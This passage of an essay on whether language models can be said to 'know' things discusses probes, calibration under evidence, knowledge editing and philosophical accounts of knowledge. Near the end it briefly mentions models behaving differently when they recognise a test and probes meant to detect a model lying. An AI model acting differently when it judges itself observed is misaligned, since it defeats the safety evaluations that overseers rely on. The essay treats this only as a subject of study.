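The first three detectors are trained probes. In Mistral, the same kinds of probe scored 0.57–0.63 against associated errors and 0.81–0.92 against other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

This result follows partly from how they sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated when the answers depended strongly on the subject, as many correct answers do, so the two are naturally hard to tell apart. But disturbing the activations at the name and at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, and those tests played no part in the sorting. The probes did detect a weak difference, since a score of 0.69 is better than guessing.

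Blocking attention also removes both what a model has stored about a person and what it infers from the sound of the name, so it can't separate the two. Some of the associated errors may therefore be guesses like "Italian" for Ceccaldi. This makes the results hard to compare with those of Saynova and colleagues, who found different patterns for name-based guesses and exact recall.

A reliabilist could find a signal of recall somewhat useful, because it is evidence about the process behind an answer, but would also need to know how often recall is right. On questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA answered 52% correctly and made associated errors on 14%. If we ignore the unassociated errors, recall was right about 79% of the time (52/66), which may be enough for justification but is far from certainty.

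Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about as often as it refused questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%, so the model couldn't easily learn to recognize these errors either.

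### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A justified believer should also respond to new evidence. In probability terms, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if

P(H | E) > P(H),

which means that H is more probable given E than without it. Not every statement that names the right answer is good evidence for it. Suppose someone chooses one of four equally likely answers at random and happens to pick the right one. They had a 1 in 4 chance of choosing that answer whether or not it was correct, so their choice should leave our credence in it at 0.25.

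Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. One kind, which they call coincidental evidence, reached the right answer by luck, for example through a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. These are the results for GPT-4o, based on 200 questions of each type:

| Evidence supplied | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
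|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| Good | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
| Conflicting with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, though it should have changed nothing. With no evidence, GPT-4o was about as confident in mathematics as in science, though it was right only a third as often in mathematics. GPT-3.5 did worse, since misleading evidence raised its average confidence in mathematics from 74% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

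Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't handle coincidental evidence well. This evidence contains the right answer but gives poor reasons for it. The models adopted the answers anyway, which raised their accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell slightly, which may reflect the poor reasons. But when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples, it tended to rise.

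The comparison doesn't quite test the formula, either. The formula concerns one hypothesis, while the table gives average confidence in whatever answer the model chose. If misleading evidence leads a model to change its answer, its confidence in the new answer may be reasonable. A better test would record the model's probability for the same answer with and without the evidence. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can learn little from these figures about how well current models respond to evidence.

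### Relying on a model without justification of its own

A user can be justified in believing a model's answer because of the model's record of accuracy, even if the model itself is unjustified, like Norman, or has no beliefs at all. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Nobody thinks the thermometer has reasons, but someone who has checked it against other thermometers can justifiably rely on it.

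The user doesn't need to know how the model works to judge whether it is reliable. In an example of Goldman's, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots at the gym. He can't describe exactly how she grips the ball or chooses an angle, but he can reasonably conclude that her technique is reliable. His evidence comes only from shots at the gym, though, so he has much less reason to expect her to do as well outdoors in a strong wind.

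A probe's record has the same limit. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that read one model's activations to detect unsupported claims in text written by another model. The probes did well on new examples from the benchmark they were trained on, but the paper warns that people labelled the training and test examples under the same conventions. The result therefore can't show whether the probes detect unsupported claims in general or only what those conventions count as unsupported.

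Errors that are rare in a test can also become common in use. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors made up about 1% of LLaMA's answers on the least popular subjects but 14% on the most popular. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unassociated errors and 30% of associated ones, and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. This is roughly what the best probe's AUROC figures suggest. For 100 questions about popular subjects, the results would be:

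| Kind of answer | Before the detector | After the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 46.8 |
| Associated error | 14 | 9.8 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 6.8 |

The detector reduces the share of wrong answers from 48% to about 26%. But associated errors, which it handles worst, now make up 59% of the mistakes, up from 29%. A user who trusted the detector because it had worked well on obscure subjects would be relying on it even though most of the remaining errors are of this kind.

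Records also go out of date. Matthew Frise points out that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another; for example, weather forecasts are better now than they were 20 years ago. A model's record may become less relevant when the facts change after its training, or when the company replaces it with a new version.

Checking the record against something other than the model is also important. Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows and concludes each time that the gauge is right. After many readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but her method could never have shown that it was wrong. A researcher who uses a model to label statements and then tests a probe of the same model on those labels risks a similar mistake, since an error shared by the labels and the probe would look like a success.

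When nobody can check the answer to a question, the best available evidence is indirect, such as the probe's accuracy on questions that seem similar and whether it stayed accurate when researchers deliberately changed the kind of question. For example, if a probe had learned to recognize plausible names, its accuracy would drop in a test on people with misleading names.

A model's good record can stop being a reason to trust a particular answer once someone learns how the model produced it. Someone who knows that a model is usually right about actors may reasonably accept its answer that Marco Bellini's native language is Italian. If they then learn that the model based the answer on his name, and that Bellini is a stage name, they no longer have a good reason to believe it, even though it is correct.

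## Whether researchers should say "knows" at all

Users can check how often a model is right and decide when to rely on it without saying that it knows anything, and researchers could do the same in their papers. The philosophers Fierro and colleagues surveyed were much less willing than the computer scientists to say that models know things, and some philosophers advise against talking this way. Others think everyday words like "believes" may literally describe language models, or that researchers only need a narrower or newer sense of "knows".

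### What an encyclopedia knows

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues for caution with an example. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might then remark that both of them knew. Shanahan doesn't object to this as a casual remark, like "my phone thinks we're in the car park", but he thinks it is literally true only of Bob.

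To explain why, Shanahan distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, which only takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, from the system around it, such as a chatbot. A bare model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". It may also give "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a fact that can be known. So knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. Shanahan accepts that a bare model encodes, stores or contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech, and he thinks saying that a bare model "knows" something is one too.

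It at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs. Shanahan thinks a simple chatbot does not, because believing things about the world requires being able to revise those beliefs in light of evidence from it. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) illustrates the ordinary use of "belief" with a person who, when asked whether a nearby pot is full of water, can go and look. Shanahan also corrects the common misreading that he meant language models are *just* next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. His point was about when a word is appropriate, and he thinks we need less caution as systems gain vision, web search, the ability to run code, and robot or virtual bodies.

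Leading models now have most of these abilities. A coding agent that expects a program to work, runs it, sees an error and revises its diagnosis is doing something a lot like looking in the pot. By Shanahan's own standard, his advice has less force than it had in 2022. It still has some force because he was also cautious about SayCan, a 2022 robot system in which a language model proposed steps such as finding a sponge and a separate module judged which steps were possible. The robot acted in the world, but its language model had learned only from text, not from talking to people while doing things with them.

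Levinstein and Herrmann reply to a different part of the argument, the claim that nothing inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth because the model only predicts words. They compare the model with an investor who cares only about profit but needs beliefs about companies to make it. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text in the same way. For example, a model that expected hobbits in an English local newspaper would predict its text badly, although Shanahan says that the difference between a real astronaut and the hobbit Frodo is invisible at the level of what the model does.

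Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, because theoretical work describes cases where an organism does better by misjudging its situation, or by not learning from its surroundings at all. Their reply refutes the claim that predicting words rules out tracking truth, but it doesn't show that a bare model can check anything against the world. They also leave open whether the quantities a model computes amount to a model of the world, and so whether those quantities could be true or false.

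### Beliefs, desires and a board game

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examine the evidence on whether folk psychology, which explains behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, applies to language models. They also reply to several arguments that it doesn't. We explain each other's behavior this way, and we will want to know whether we can do the same with AI systems or are only using an elaborate metaphor. The answer also matters for ethics, because on some views a being can be harmed if it has desires that can go unsatisfied, and for warnings that AI systems may pursue dangerous goals, which assume that the systems have goals.

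Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But the activations might record only the moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from them. So the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that it was using information about the board in its activations.

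Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world according to several leading theories of representation. They admit that Othello is a limited example, because its rules are like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Other evidence relates more directly to the physical world. For example, Llama-2 learned only from text, but its activations contain a rough map of where places are.

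Nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations of the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these dispositions inconclusive. The way models play games suggests that they make plans, but it's unclear whether what they write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Even much stronger evidence would support "believes" more than "knows", since a model can act on a false representation of the world.

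### Tacit knowledge

Most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. Noam Chomsky said that they know the rules tacitly. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules would fit what a person says, and asked how we could tell which set guides them if they can't state any. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies gave an account of tacit knowledge under which we could tell by looking at what causes the behavior. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that this account fits at least some language models.

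Tacit knowledge, in this sense, requires less than explicit knowledge but more than conforming to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it answers "Paris" by looking up a stored sentence about the capital of France. Conforming to a rule requires only behavior that fits it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. Its answers wouldn't show which rule, if either, describes what happens inside it.

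Davies's main condition, causal systematicity, requires answers with related meanings to have a common cause inside the system. If a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris when asked in ten different wordings, one mechanism should produce all ten answers. A model that had memorized an answer to each wording separately would give the same answers but fail the condition.

Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening. Suppose they change whatever leads a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", so that it answers "Rome" instead:

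| Prompt | Answer if there is a common cause | Answer if the model memorized each wording |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin |

To be evidence of a common cause, then, the change has to spread to other wordings of the same fact and leave other facts alone. Budding finds both results in a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights in a middle layer of GPT-J to change single facts. The answers to most other wordings changed too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

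Davies himself thought neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge. He also required inputs with a common meaning to share some property that triggers the common mechanism, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations needn't be identical, as long as they are close together and lead to the same processing, which the spread of the edits suggests they do.

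The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the part where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. So a successful edit may add a new cause of the model's answers without revealing the original one. The result also depends on which answers we think should change together. A model that really placed the tower in Rome should also suggest walking from it to the Colosseum, and Slocum and colleagues found that claims implanted by editing weights did poorly on more demanding tests like this. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes from an early model.

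It is also debatable whether tacit knowledge is knowledge. Budding mentions that knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is, while tacit knowledge does not require this, and that people can use their beliefs for many more purposes than their tacit knowledge of grammar. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge also don't require truth. After a successful edit, the model's wrong answers about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, so by those conditions the model would tacitly know that the tower is in Rome. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" mostly because Davies and AI researchers already use it. Meng and colleagues also used the term "factual associations", which Shanahan commends and which avoids these problems.

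### A separate concept for machines

We could define a kind of knowledge for models instead of asking whether they meet a standard meant for people. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul did this by defining *instrumental knowledge*, which a model has if it succeeds at generating text in some kind of task, such as summarizing. They distinguish it from *worldly knowledge*, the kind people have, which involves understanding the things in the world and what causes what.

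A model that gives good directions around Paris has instrumental knowledge of that task. If it worked out the directions from something like a map, and could use the same map to find a detour when a bridge closed, that would be a step towards worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul suggest that models may learn the structure of their tasks, and that this structure may reflect how the world works. They admit that getting from there to worldly knowledge takes a leap of faith.

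Instrumental knowledge leaves out much of what human knowledge involves. It doesn't require reasons or an understanding of causes. It also doesn't require every answer to be true, since a model can succeed at a task overall while getting some of it wrong. This makes it easy to measure, but readers who see the word "knowledge" may still assume that a model meets these requirements.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole approach. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They also think "instrumental" is the wrong word, because psychologists use it for what animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

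Goddu and colleagues' other main argument is that no amount of prediction can produce an understanding of causes. Someone who sees colored lights on a wall repeat green, yellow, red could correctly predict that green comes next after red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change them.

The example shows only that *some* predictions don't require such understanding. Suppose you also had to predict what would happen to the lights if somebody closed the curtains, cut the power in the street or parked a truck outside the window. If you kept getting this right for new kinds of interference, you would probably have some idea of what produces the lights. Language models often have to predict text about such events, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do it by representing causes.

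The comparison with maps is harder to settle. Goddu and colleagues say that language models perform our tasks and have none of their own. A guide dog also performs its owner's tasks, and it may well know the way home, but it has goals of its own too, such as getting food. Models that act for hours at a time, try things and learn from the results are much less like maps than the chatbots of 2024 were. But this won't persuade someone who thinks that only living things can have tasks of their own, and it's hard to see what a model could do to change their mind.

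Hilary Kornblith's view would make the choice of concept less arbitrary. He holds that knowledge is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever words we use, as gold does. On his account, the study of animal minds and behavior identifies this kind as knowledge in the reliabilist sense. We could then discover whether a machine has it. Stephens, in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, replies that several successful theories use knowledge to explain things, but not all in the reliabilist sense. This would leave room for a concept made for machines, provided it explained something. But if instrumental knowledge is simply success at a task, it can't explain why a model succeeds.

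### Knowing as being able

Perhaps researchers are wrong to look for a state that constitutes knowing. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether someone who knows how to play chess knows it all the time or only while making a move. Neither answer sounds right, because knowing doesn't go on for a while and then stop, as a pain does. He remarks that we use "knows" much as we use "can" and "is able to".

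In one of Wittgenstein's examples, A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B, who is watching, says "Now I can go on!" B may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just have continued the series without thinking of anything. None of these is the same as knowing how to go on, since the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. Wittgenstein adds that even if he found something that happened in every case, he would still have to ask why *that* should be the understanding. We could ask the same about a direction in a model's activations that always accompanies correct answers.

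*Knowledge as a Capacity* (Longworth, 2025) explains that Gilbert Ryle held a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle called "believe" a tendency verb and "know" a capacity verb, which describes being able to get things right. We say that a child can tell the time only if they are right regularly, wherever the hands of the clock are, and not just occasionally by guessing. So knowledge still requires truth on this view, but it doesn't consist of a single act or state. Someone who knows that the ice is thin may keep to the edge, warn a friend or go home. Ryle thought that when philosophers looked for one special act of knowing behind such behavior and couldn't observe it, they placed it in a "secret grotto" inside the person.

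Following two other philosophers, Longworth reads Ryle as saying that knowledge is the capacity to act in the light of the facts. An example from Jennifer Hornsby shows what this adds. Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a friend told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend had no idea whether it was and just didn't want him skating there, but by chance the ice is thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he *believes* the ice is thin, but not because it *is* thin. A model that guesses an actor's native language from a stage name is in much the same position when it happens to be right.

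By Ryle's standard, Gemma didn't know who makes the Volvo B58, since only the trained probe picked out the right answer, and being able to answer with a probe's help doesn't count as being able to answer.

John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher, offered a rival to Ryle's account. Like Ryle, he thought that the knowledge we keep while asleep is a capacity, but he thought it was a capacity for something more basic, being consciously aware of a fact. Longworth argues that Ryle gave no good reason to prefer his own account. If Cook Wilson was right, a model with all the abilities Ryle describes would still not know anything unless it was also capable of conscious awareness.

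Researchers can reply that, whatever "know" means, they need to measure something inside the model. A manufacturer who wants to predict whether a new kind of glass will break in the cold has good reason to study its molecular structure, even though being fragile isn't the same as having that structure. Nobody can test a model in every situation, and it may behave differently when it classifies its situation as a test, so researchers have good reason to look for the states that give a model its abilities. But this gives them no reason to call those states knowledge, just as the manufacturer has no reason to call a molecular structure "fragility".

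Wittgenstein's own remarks leave room for this kind of research. He says that if knowing the alphabet were a state of some apparatus in the mind or brain, we would need a second way to identify that state, based on how the apparatus is built rather than what it does. He also imagines teachers training people to read aloud mechanically. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil really read first, because learning to read was a change in the pupil's behavior. But we could say that a reading machine began to read when certain wires were connected.

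A language model resembles the pupil because it acquired its abilities through training, and the machine because researchers can inspect all its connections. Wittgenstein asked someone who hoped to find the moment of reading in the brain what they actually knew about the brain's workings. Researchers know far more about the inside of a language model, but they still need to see what the model can do before they can tell which of its billions of connections matter for reading, or for knowing where Burundi is.

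### Three sentences rewritten

Whichever of these views is right, researchers can usually describe their results without the word "knows". The first sentence in this table comes from *LLMPEDIA* (2026), in which Saeed and Razniewski had language models write an encyclopedia from memory. The other two are the titles of papers by Azaria and Mitchell and by Needham and colleagues.

| Original | Rewritten |
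|---|---|
| "LLMs encode knowledge across an enormous space of subjects" | Without looking anything up, language models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles, and of the claims we checked, this percentage were true. |
| "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" | Small networks that we trained on a model's activations could tell true statements from false ones on a new subject more often than chance. |
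| "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" | When we asked models whether transcripts came from tests, the best one scored a random test above a random real conversation 83% of the time. |

The new versions are longer and duller and would make poor titles, but they make it easier to see how much evidence there is. The original sentence in *LLMPEDIA* cites only a 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues, in which the best model filled about a third of the gaps correctly. The encyclopedia itself is much better evidence of how many subjects models can write about.

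Some of what disappears was never part of the results. Azaria and Mitchell's title, for example, suggests a conflict between what the model said and what it believed, which the experiment didn't test. But the rewritten sentence also leaves out the reason to train such a network, which is that it might one day help to catch a model in a lie. Similarly, few people would care how well a model can sort transcripts if this had no bearing on safety tests.

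The rewritten sentences also contain no predictions. If we hear that someone knows where the Eiffel Tower is, we expect them to give the same answer in other words, to plan a trip there, and to notice if a postcard puts it in Rome. A researcher who writes that a model "knows" this may expect the same of the model, and may be right. Listing those expectations next to the result would be more useful, because others could then test them.
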